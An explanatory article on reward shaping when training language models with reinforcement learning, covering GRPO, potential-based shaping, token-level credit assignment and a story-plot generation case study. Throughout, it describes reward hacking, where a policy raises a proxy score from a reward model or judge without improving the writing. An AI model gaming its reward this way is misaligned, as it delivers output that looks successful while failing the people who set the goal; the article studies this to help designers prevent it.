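# Reward shaping for text generation with reinforcement learning: how shaped rewards are designed and where they get gamed

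## How reinforcement learning trains a text generator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that measures how well it did (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and story generators, acts by writing text. A program or another model scores the text, and training shifts the language model towards writing that scores higher. Reward shaping means designing that score, or adding to it, so that training goes faster or in a better direction. This is difficult for stories and other prose because nobody has an exact measure of how good a story is, and a substitute measure can rise while the writing gets worse.

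Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of human text. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explained that this teaches the model to imitate people, mistakes included, when users want a good answer. The researchers hired about 80 contractors to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then used reinforcement learning to train models to write the kind of summary the contractors preferred. Human readers rated the output of one such model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), above that of a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

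### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the text so far is "The keeper climbed the", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps 0.5 for "stairs", 0.2 for "tower" and a tiny one for "piano". It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

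*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state, is the language model itself. An episode is one complete text, also called a rollout when the policy produces it during training. The chosen token is always added to the end of the text, so the only randomness comes from how the policy samples tokens, whereas a robot's movements can also have unpredictable effects on its surroundings.

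The reward is typically zero for every token except the last, when the scorer sees the finished text. This reward is called sparse because a story of a thousand tokens involves a thousand choices but receives only one score. Many reinforcement learning systems discount future rewards, so that a reward ten steps away counts for less than an immediate one. Designers of text generators nearly always turn discounting off, so a story's score counts in full whatever its length. With discounting on, the same score would count for less at the end of a longer text, and training would favour shorter texts.

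*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes a simpler formulation in which the whole text counts as a single action with a single reward. If the only reward comes at the end, the two formulations lead to much the same training. They differ when a designer wants to reward progress partway through a story, because a single action has no intermediate steps to reward.

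### The policy gradient

Training has to find a small change to the policy's parameters that raises the expected reward, the average score over all the texts that the policy might write. There is an obstacle. The scorer may be a program that returns only "right" or "wrong", and calculus cannot trace how a nudge to the parameters would alter its verdict. Policy gradient methods get round this by differentiating only the policy's own probabilities and treating the score as a plain number. In the form that Lambert gives,

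$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and J(θ) for the expected reward. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to token a after text s, and ∇ is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change. A is the advantage, which is how much better the rollout scored than some reference level. 𝔼 is an average over rollouts, in practice the batch that the policy has just written. Following this gradient makes each token of a sampled text more probable if the text scored above the reference level and less probable if it scored below, in proportion to the margin.

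A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the update from a single reward for the whole text splits into one term per token.

If every score lies between 0 and 1 and no reference level, or baseline, is subtracted, training raises the probability of every sampled text, including the worst. It favors better texts only by raising their probabilities more, which works over a very large number of samples but is erratic over a few dozen. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token steadies the individual updates without changing the average gradient.

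### Comparing stories within a group

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for its summaries, the baseline comes from a second network that predicts how well an unfinished text will score. That network is typically about as large as the policy and uses a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less of both. The policy writes several texts for the same prompt, and the group's average score serves as the baseline.

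Take a group of four stories with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.45.

| Story | Score | Advantage (score minus mean) | Advantage divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.25 | −1.15 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| D | 0.8 | +0.35 | +1.61 |

The update raises the probability of every token in story D and lowers that of every token in the other three, most strongly in A. GRPO also keeps a limit from PPO. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction the update favours, that token stops contributing to the update until the policy generates a new batch.

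Because the advantages sum to zero, the best of four bad stories still gets a positive advantage if their scores differ. A bonus that all four receive equally has no effect, since the subtraction cancels it. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that such groups became more common as a model got better at maths, because it answered more questions correctly on every attempt. The system therefore kept sampling until the batch contained only questions with both right and wrong attempts.

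The single number also applies to the whole text. If story A opened with a superb paragraph and then fell apart, the update makes the opening less likely along with the rest. Good openings appear more often in above-average stories than in poor ones, so they become more likely again, but only over many groups. This slowness is the main reason to add rewards partway through the text.

The table's last column shows the original version of GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Lambert points out that this step introduces a bias, because groups whose scores barely differ get advantages as large as those of any other group. If the four stories had scored 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.48, a spread ten times narrower, the last column would have been identical. This can be useful for maths, where a question that one attempt in sixteen solves is worth learning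 from, but it looks riskier for stories, where a gap of 0.02 may be just noise in the scorer. With the division, the model would train on that gap as strongly as on a much larger one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) leave out the division and use the plain difference from the mean.

In their story-writing experiment, each training step used 32 prompts, and the policy wrote 16 stories for each, making 512 rollouts per step. Over 200 steps, it wrote roughly 100,000 stories, each a new attempt at whatever would earn a high score.

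### Where the score comes from

If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, a program can compare the answer with 408 and return a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) based its reasoning training on checks like this. Rules compared maths answers with the known solution, and a compiler ran code against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to responses that set out their reasoning in the required format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, yet the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. By October 2026, Baldo and colleagues were describing such verifiable rewards as the standard.

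A check of the final answer can give full reward to a model that reached the right number by bad reasoning, but there is no dispute about whether the number is right.

There is no comparable test for whether a story is good. A program can count the story's words or confirm that a lighthouse appears in it, but neither check shows whether the ending works. Yang and colleagues note that human annotators also disagree substantially about creative work. The designer therefore uses a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly.

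For prose, the proxy usually comes from another model. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two texts people would prefer. An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts, and its output is used as the reward. The judge often uses a rubric, a written list of criteria, and scores the text on each one.

OpenAI wrote in 2020 that "the reward model is only a proxy for human preferences". The model had learned from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. Reinforcement learning moves the policy out of that range, towards whatever texts the reward model scores highest, and people may or may not like those texts. When the reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls, researchers call it reward gaming or reward hacking.

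DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of their reasoning training because of the risk of reward hacking. They did use them for general requests, which rules could not score. However, they included preference-based rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure tended to lead to reward hacking.

Designers usually limit how far training changes the policy with a KL penalty, which penalizes moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. OpenAI used one in its summarization work. The penalty has become less common in maths training, and *DAPO* drops it, arguing that a reasoning model can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. That argument applies poorly to fiction, because the score is only a proxy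 and the starting model's fluency is part of what the designer hopes to keep.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who proposed in 1938 that a trainer could build up complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions. In reinforcement learning, shaping means adding an extra reward for steps in the right direction. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its main purpose is to turn a sparse reward into a dense one, with feedback before the task ends, so that learning converges sooner.

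A system trained with supplementary rewards can learn to collect them and neglect the task. Reward shaping in the strict sense excludes this by definition, because it covers only additions that speed learning while ensuring that the best policy under the original reward remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions have this property. In work on language models, *Length Value Model* (2026) constructs an addition of this kind from a model of text length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that its own rewards fall outside the guarantee and that a bonus given at every step can favour dragging the task out.

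Most papers on language models use "reward shaping" far more loosely, for any design or transformation of the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use it for clipping a reward model's scores, rescaling them, or passing them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at high scores. A sigmoid keeps individual texts in the same order but can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose one policy's stories always score 2, while another's score 0 half the time and 5 the other half. The second policy has the higher average on raw scores, 2.5 to 2, but the first has the higher average after the sigmoid, 0.88 to 0.75.

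Other rewards loosely called shaping change the goal on purpose. *DAPO* includes a component called "Overlong Reward Shaping", which starts reducing the reward once an answer passes 16,384 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The best policy must now stay within the limit as well as answer correctly, which the original reward did not require. DeepSeek's researchers also changed the goal when their model began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. They added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Performance dropped slightly, but they accepted the loss because the text became easier to read.

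A single work can mix the two meanings. Yang and colleagues define shaping as a change that speeds learning or biases behaviour "without substantially altering the optimal policy", which is close to the strict sense. But their examples are rewards for length, format, style and readability, which are shaping only in the loose sense because they are meant to change what the policy ends up writing. The difference matters in practice because strict shaping comes with a proof that the additions cannot make a worse policy the top scorer, while a loose change to the reward has to be tested by experiment. Both meanings occur in the sections that follow, marked as strict or loose.

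## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

In the best-known failure of a shaped reward, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained the cyclist to stay upright and reach a particular place. Because a beginner almost never gets there by chance, they added a reward for progress towards the goal, but no penalty for moving away. The cyclist could therefore earn reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lose nothing on the part that led back.

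Ng and colleagues traced failures of this kind to added rewards that lack a particular mathematical form, and proved that added rewards with that form leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their theorem is the basis of shaping in the strict sense.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer first picks a potential, a function Φ (phi) that gives every state a number. Any function will do, though a useful one gives higher numbers to states from which success is more likely. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, it earns the ordinary reward plus

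$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is 1 for nearly all text generators. With γ = 1, the added reward is the change in potential. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding ten metres closer would add 10 to the reward, riding ten metres away would subtract 10, and riding a full circle would add nothing.

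According to the theorem, a policy that is best with these additions is also best without them. The proof takes three steps when γ = 1. Suppose that an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. First, add up everything that the shaping contributes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added when the system arrives in that state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain. Setting the potential of every end state to zero leaves −Φ(s₀). The starting state is fixed before the policy acts, so shaping subtracts the same number from every policy's expected reward and leaves their ranking unchanged.

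The same argument works from any point partway through. The course notes *Reward Shaping* show that shaping shifts every policy's expected future reward from a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the comparison between possible next steps does not change either.

When γ is below 1, the shaping terms cancel exactly only if Φ(s′) is multiplied by γ. Without this factor, an agent can gain reward by going in loops. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a loop raises the potential by 0.4 and then lowers it by 0.4 one step later, the rise counts in full but the fall counts for only 0.36, so each lap gives a small net gain.

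### A plot that meets and parts

A shaped reward can also lead a story generator to repeat events. Suppose the generator writes a plot one event at a time and earns a reward of 1 if the plot ends with one character admiring another. This example adapts a goal from *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018), which cites the theorem but rewards each verb directly. In love stories, "meet" tends to come shortly before "admire", so suppose we add a bonus of 0.5 for every "meet". The plot "start, meet, admire" then earns 1.5, while a plot in which the characters meet three times, parting in between, before the same ending earns 2.5.

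We can instead replace the bonus with potentials of 0 at the start, 0.5 after "meet", 0.1 after "leave" and 0 at the end. The longer plot then earns the following.

| Event | Reward with a bonus for "meet" | Reward with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| meet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| leave | 0 | −0.4 |
| meet | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| leave | 0 | −0.4 |
| meet | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| admire (end) | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **1** |

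The short plot earns 0.5 for "meet" and 0.5 for "admire", also for a total of 1. The generator still gets early feedback because meeting is rewarded immediately, but parting and meeting again adds no net reward.

The potential must be zero wherever a plot ends. Suppose a plot could stop at "meet" and keep that state's potential of 0.5. Stopping there would earn 0.5, although the original reward for it is zero. If the generator reached "admire" in fewer than half of its attempts, it would earn more on average by stopping at "meet". A designer who learns the potential from data has to set the final value to zero explicitly, because a learned function will rarely output zero there.

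### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any addition to the reward that lacks the potential form may make a worse policy the best one "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Each such addition has this effect in some possible task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. The converse therefore doesn't establish that all useful shaping must have the potential form, although readers sometimes take it that way, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out.

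In text generation, the designer knows that the policy can never return to an earlier state, because each token makes the text longer. Bonuses can still add up as the text grows. With γ = 1, shaping preserves the ranking of finished texts under any scorer if the added rewards sum to the same total for every finished text the policy could write for a given prompt. If two finished texts receive different totals, the added rewards would reverse their ranking under some scorer that gives a slightly higher score to the text with the smaller total.

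### What a potential can improve

Strict shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so its only benefit is to make learning easier. Ng and colleagues identified the ideal potential for each state as the reward that the best policy would expect to collect from that state onwards. With that potential, the best next step has a value of zero and every worse step a negative one, so the learner can tell good choices from bad by looking one step ahead. However, a designer who knew this potential would already have solved the task. A poor potential can slow learning by drawing the learner towards unpromising states, but it cannot make them the best ones.

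Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learning algorithms that keep a running estimate of how good each action is, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as starting the estimates at the potential's values. The potential is thus a first guess, which experience then corrects. The result does not carry over directly to language models, which learn by adjusting a neural network, but it shows why a bad guess slows learning without changing the behaviour finally learned.

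However, nobody trains a language model to the true optimum. Two training runs with the same best policy can produce quite different stories after 200 steps, and the theorem does not cover which will be better.

The basic guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. The length predictor in *Length Value Model* gives feedback at every token without directly rewarding short texts, but the guarantee no longer applies directly if training updates the predictor alongside the policy. Bahrpeyma describes a partial remedy, a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko in which each step adds the new state's value under the updated potential and subtracts the previous state's value under the old one. Each step then subtracts what the last one added, so the sum telescopes again. However, Bahrpeyma cautions against claiming the original guarantee when the potential depends on the learner's own changing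 estimates.

### Why GRPO cancels the additions

For a text generator, the shaping rewards over a whole output sum to minus the potential of the prompt. All rollouts in a GRPO group share the same prompt, so this sum is the same for each of them, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

In the usual setup, with one score per output, strict shaping therefore has no effect. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the shared advantage as a fundamental limitation for tasks in which different steps should receive different credit. Shaping can help only if the training method assigns credit token by token.

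Even then, the effect of shaping depends on how much of the later reward the method credits to each token. Story A from the previous section opened superbly, fell apart and scored 0.2. Suppose the potential is the expected final score, which is 0.4 at the prompt and 0.7 after the opening. The opening then earns +0.3, and the rest of the story, which takes the potential from 0.7 to the final score of 0.2, earns −0.5. If the method credits each token with all the reward that follows it, the first token gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the good opening becomes less likely because of the bad ending. If the method credits tokens mainly with the reward that comes soon afterwards, the opening becomes more likely and the collapse less likely. PPO has a setting that moves between these two extremes, so it suits shaping better than standard GRPO does.

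*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (2026) applies potential-based shaping to conversation. The potential is zero before the first turn and after the last, so the total reward for a conversation does not change. A turn earns credit when it raises the potential, for example by drawing out information the agent needs for its plan. The last turn receives the final reward minus the credit earned by earlier turns. The training uses PPO and places each reward on the last token of its turn.

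### Spreading a final score over tokens

A designer who has only a reward model still needs a way to decide how much each token contributed to the score. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. They divided the final score among the tokens in proportion to these weights and trained with PPO. For comparison, they also trained with the whole score on the last token and with the score spread evenly. The average rewards during training were as follows.

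| Task | By attention | All at the end | Evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Answers in a dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On the film reviews, the attention method matched the performance of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. On the summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. On the dialogue task, spreading the score evenly produced most of the gain, even though it gave no information about which tokens mattered. Length seems to explain part of this. When Chan and colleagues required film reviews of 140–160 tokens, training with a single reward at the end often broke down, while every method that gave rewards along the way remained stable. They did not search extensively for settings that might have prevented the breakdowns.

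They present their method as potential-based shaping, but it doesn't quite fit the definition. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention weights of the tokens so far. Midway through a text, the final score still depends on tokens the policy has not yet sampled, so the potential is not really a function of the text so far. It is also not zero at the end. If the designer adds the shares to the original reward, every text's total doubles. If the designer mixes the two in proportions that sum to 1, as in the experiments, every total stays the same. The ranking of texts is unchanged in both cases simply because every total is the original score multiplied by the same constant, although doubling halves the relative weight of any KL penalty. Bahrpeyma accordingly classes the method as redistribution, which moves the existing reward around without adding to it.

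Attention weights are also always positive, so a text with a good score gives positive credit to every token, including those in its worst paragraph. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the reward model to score the text after every token and rewarding each token with the change in score, which can be negative. If a story's score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 with one sentence and falls to 0.4 with the next, the sentences receive +0.2 and −0.1. The rewards for the whole text add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. This fits the theorem exactly, with the reward model's score for the unfinished text as the potential. Reward models are trained on finished texts, so their scores for half a story may be unreliable, but the theorem holds for any potential.

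In a question-answering experiment with LLaMA-7B, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO. The attention method scored 28.5% and earned a lower reward than ordinary PPO. The benefit was less clear with the newer LLaMA3-8B, where wins rose from 38% to 44.5% but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%, so the margin between them hardly changed.

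Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards, adjusting the last one to keep the total the same. Training on these noisy rewards still worked better than training on a single final reward. They conclude that the division need not be accurate to be useful, and the even spread in the earlier dialogue experiment supports this. But the attention method failed in their own results, so it seems that a rough division can help, while a systematically misleading one can work less well than no division.

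Later methods try to divide the score in a more principled way. *SCAR* (2025) splits it among segments of text by their Shapley values, which in game theory measure each participant's average contribution across different combinations of the others. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies redistribution to GRPO for mathematical reasoning. It cuts the reasoning into segments, estimates how much each one raises the model's own probability of producing a known answer and solution, and gives each segment a proportional share of the advantage. The shares must sum to 1 so that the total stays the same. According to the paper, several popular variants of GRPO break this rule and so change the optimum. However, the paper's main experiment scales the shares so that their absolute values sum to 1, which satisfies the rule only if no share is negative.

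Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 85.0% to 90.8% on AIME 2024 and from 44.2% to 47.5% on AIME 2026, but lowered it from 60.0% to 58.3% on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so each difference is less than two questions. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation. The method also needs a reference solution, which a story prompt doesn't have.

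The method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) needs only a reward model, which makes it easier to apply to prose. It starts from GRPO's single advantage for the whole text and uses the reward model's gradients to estimate, for each token, whether the planned update would raise the score. It gives more weight to tokens where the update would do so. The weights average 1 and are never negative, so all the tokens in a good text are still reinforced, but by different amounts. In four settings, with two model families of 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, the method beat GRPO on every measure, including a test that covers writing along with reasoning and coding. Its theoretical support is weaker than that of strict shaping. The theorem does not apply because the method changes the update rather than the reward, and the paper's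 own proof covers only the predicted effect of a single small step.

### Additions that change what is best

Strict shaping keeps the highest-scoring behaviour the same, even when the score is wrong. If a reward model gives its highest score to purple prose, the best policy after strict shaping still writes purple prose, and may learn to do so sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that making optimisation more effective could worsen over-optimisation. They saw no sign of this but did not study it fully.

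That is why designers often add terms that fail the test. Suppose a scorer gives story A 0.7 and story B 0.6. Each row below shows one common addition, with invented numbers.

| Addition | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Bonus of 0.0005 per token | 800 tokens: 1.1 | 1,200 tokens: 1.2 |
| Penalty of 0.05 per repeated phrase | 4 repeats: 0.5 | No repeats: 0.6 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for first-person narration | Third person: 0.7 | First person: 0.8 |
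| KL penalty | Charge of 0.3: 0.4 | Charge of 0.1: 0.5 |

Every addition to the reward reverses the ranking of the two stories because it changes their total scores by different amounts. Even the style bonus does this, though a story can earn it only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that a one-time bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which outcome scores highest.

The designer may want all these reversals. B is better for a reader who asked for a long story. The repetition penalty may correct a reward model that fails to penalise the same phrase on every page, and the KL penalty keeps the policy near the fluent prose of the reference model. In each case the designer has a preference that the score leaves out, or distrusts the score, so a guarantee that the highest-scoring output stays the best would defeat the purpose.

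Bahrpeyma describes a technique that makes such a bonus safe by giving it during an episode and taking all of it back by the end. The generator could receive 0.2 when its narrator first writes "I" and lose that 0.2 with the last token. This would encourage first-person stories early on, but they would remain the best only if the scorer rated them highest without the bonus. The technique therefore doesn't help someone who wants first-person stories regardless of how they score.

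Without the guarantee, an added term can make the worse text score higher. The repetition penalty applies to deliberate refrains as well as careless repetition, so if story A is a ballad, the penalty has rejected the better text for a feature of its form. Whether an addition changes the ranking depends largely on its size. A style bonus of 0.05 would have left A ahead by 0.7 to 0.65, but a designer rarely knows the margins between good and bad stories in advance, and they shift as the policy improves. The new optimum under the KL penalty has a formula, but to see the effect of the other additions, the designer has to train the model and read what it writes. Yang and colleagues add that every extra term gives the policy something new to exploit, and they recommend developing the additions and the defences against gaming together.

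## Rewarding progress towards a chosen ending

Suppose a user wants a story that ends with one character falling in love with another. A reward given only for reaching that ending would be too sparse to learn from. *Controllable Neural Story Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018) instead rewards every event in a plot, according to how often and how closely events of that kind precede the ending in existing stories. The love-story example in the previous section is adapted from the final version of this paper, published in 2019.

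### Plots as sequences of events

Their generator wrote events rather than sentences. Each event had slots for the subject, the verb, the object and one other significant word, such as the object of a preposition. Broad categories replaced individual words. "Alexander met her", for example, corresponds to a named character, the verb class "meet", the category "female" and an empty slot. The verb classes came from VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar. These categories group many differently worded sentences as the same kind of event, so patterns recur often enough to learn.

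The network first learned from film summaries to predict the next event. The researchers sorted 42,170 summaries into 100 groups by topic and kept the group that looked like romances with soap-opera plots, which contained about 34,000 events. The goal was any event with a verb from the class "admire", which they used to represent falling in love. Such a verb occurs in about a fifth of the stories.

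### The reward for each verb

The reward depends only on the event's verb, so it ignores who does what to whom. It has two parts. The first measures how close a verb v tends to come to the goal verb g:

$$r_1(v) = \log \sum_{s \in S_{v,g}} \left(l_s - d_s(v,g)\right)$$

The sum covers every story s in which v comes before g, where l is the story's length in events and d is the number of events between v and g. A verb just before the goal therefore contributes the most. Because the formula sums over stories instead of averaging them, a verb that precedes the goal in many stories also scores higher.

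The second part measures how reliably the verb leads to the goal:

$$r_2(v) = \log \frac{k_{v,g}}{N_v}$$

N is the number of times v appears in the corpus, and k is the number of times it appears before the goal verb. The final reward multiplies the two parts by a normalising constant:

$$R(v) = \alpha \, r_1(v) \, r_2(v)$$

Suppose a corpus has two invented stories, "arrive, meet, talk, admire" and "meet, argue, leave", and the goal is "admire". For "meet", only the first story counts towards r₁. It has four events, one of which separates "meet" from "admire", so r₁ = log(4 − 1) = 1.10. "Meet" appears twice in the corpus but only once before the goal, so r₂ = log(1/2) = −0.69. The product is −0.76 before normalisation. The table compares this with the products for the other two verbs that precede "admire". Its last column leaves out the logarithm in r₂.

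| Verb | r₁ | k/N | r₂ | r₁ × r₂ | r₁ × k/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrive | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| meet | 1.10 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.76 | 0.55 |
| talk | 1.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

The printed formula cannot work as intended, because no constant α makes the product rise with both parts. The fraction k/N is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. A verb that always precedes the goal gets a product of zero however close it comes, which is why "arrive" and "talk" tie. If "meet" moved next to "admire", its product would fall from −0.76 to −0.96, so coming closer to the goal would lower the reward. A negative α would reverse this, but it would also favour verbs that seldom lead to the goal.

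The paper's example rewards are positive. "Risk", which appears with the goal only once, gets 0.1856, while "marry", which precedes the goal in many stories, gets 0.8733. Some other step must have changed the numbers. Either dropping the second logarithm or scaling each part to between 0 and 1 before multiplying would give the intended behaviour, but the paper reports only that the rewards were normalised across all verbs. The README of the public code, *StoryPlot RewardShaping*, does not describe the step either. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021) reprints the formula with α equal to 1 divided by the number of verbs, which is positive, so the problem remains.

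### Why the method needed clusters

Each policy-gradient update weights an event only by its own reward, not by the rewards for later events. The network therefore learns to choose the next event for its immediate reward, and the most rewarding choice may be to jump straight towards the goal.

The reward is not potential-based, because it does not subtract the value of the previous verb. But under this training method, subtracting it would not change which event is the best choice. The previous verb is already fixed when the network selects the next one, so every candidate's reward would fall by the same amount.

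Strict shaping would not stop a plot from jumping straight to "admire" either, because one that gets there in a single step meets the goal as fully as a plot that builds up to it over five. The designers wanted a story of reasonable length, but their goal measure did not account for length.

Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs by reward and split them into clusters at the natural gaps between values. During training, if the current verb was in the third cluster, the next verb had to come from the fourth, so the plot moved towards the goal one cluster at a time. The network filled the other slots freely.

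The paper also argues that the update protects coherence, because an unlikely event produces a smaller step even when its reward is high. But for a single sampled event, the standard formula changes the chosen verb's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the score of a verb at 1% changes much more than that of one at 90%. Unlikely verbs usually have little influence because the network rarely samples them, but forcing the choice into a particular cluster weakens that protection.

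### What training achieved

Each event in the held-out data started one story. Generation stopped at the first "admire" verb, at an end token, or after 15 lines.

| Stories | Reached "admire" | Mean length in events | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network before reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 7.1 | 48.1 |
| Trained without clusters | 15.8% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Trained with clusters | 94.3% | 4.9 | 7.6 |
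| Held-out film summaries | 20.1% | 7.6 | – |

The clusters were meant to stop the network from leaping to the goal. They made the method work, but they seem to have helped mainly by making the network try useful verbs that it would otherwise have ignored. The version without clusters reached the goal less often than the untrained network did, and its stories were longer. If leaping had been the main problem, that version should have reached the goal often and early. Tambwekar and colleagues explain that it seldom produced a verb from the next cluster, so its rewards stayed low.

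Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. It fell sharply in both trained versions. The paper attributes this drop to a reward built from the corpus's verb patterns, but both versions had 200 more training passes than the baseline, so the reward may not account for all of it. The version with the lowest perplexity was the worst at reaching the goal.

Readers could not judge the event tuples directly, so 26 people translated 13 plots into short sentences. Five plots came from the trained system, five from the baseline and three from the film summaries. The researchers recruited 175 readers and excluded 25 who failed an attention check or left written answers blank. Each reader rated one story from each source on nine statements.

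Readers found the order of events more plausible in the trained system's stories than in the baseline's, and were more likely to agree that the trained system's stories followed a single plot. Both differences were significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is modest because readers judged nine statements and only five stories from each system. There was no significant difference in quality, enjoyment or whether neighbouring sentences made sense together. The film summaries still scored higher than both systems' stories on plausible order, single plot, quality and whether neighbouring sentences made sense together.

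### A goal verb is not an ending

The paper's sample story reaches its goal in nine events. A cousin dies, then Alexander insists on a visit and meets a woman. Barbara commiserates with him, and they hug. A gathering disperses to Hawaii, a community remembers the trip, unidentified people rob a pack, and the story ends with "They adored the party."

"Adore" belongs to the "admire" class, so the story counts as a success. Nobody falls in love in the last event, and the party is unrelated to the death or the hug. The program ends the story when the right kind of verb appears, whether or not the plot is resolved.

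The verb classes make the measure even looser. VerbNet's *admire-31.2* groups verbs that take a similar grammatical form and express a reaction to something, so it includes "loathe", "detest" and "mourn" as well as "adore" and "cherish". A story ending in loathing could therefore satisfy a goal chosen to represent love. In the sample story, the hug came from an event in the "marry" class, so it would have counted as success if the goal had been a wedding.

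### From events to full sentences

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tried the reward on GPT-2, a language model that wrote readable sentences, using a corpus of science-fiction plots. They could no longer choose the next verb from a fixed cluster, because replacing a verb in a finished sentence often made it nonsensical. Instead, a sentence earned full reward if its verb stayed in the current cluster or moved to the next one, and nothing if it moved backwards. For longer jumps forward, they divided the reward by the number of clusters moved, so a jump of four earned a quarter.

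They also tried leaving GPT-2 unchanged and training a second model to choose among its sentences. GPT-2 generated up to 25 continuations, and the second model estimated how far each would advance the plot, using a graph of the characters and their relationships. The table shows how often each method produced a sentence with the goal verb.

| Method | "Admire" | "Discover" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 18.9% |
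| GPT-2 trained on the reward | 42.0% | 33.5% |
| Unchanged GPT-2 with a trained chooser | 91.7% | 98.1% |
| Trained GPT-2 with a trained chooser | 94.7% | 98.7% |

Training GPT-2 directly with the reward more than doubled its success at reaching the goal "admire", but readers generally preferred the untrained model. When they compared how well neighbouring sentences fitted together, 39% chose the untrained model and 16% the trained one, and the rest called it a tie. For grammar, the figures were 39% and 6%. The trained model did better only at avoiding repetition.

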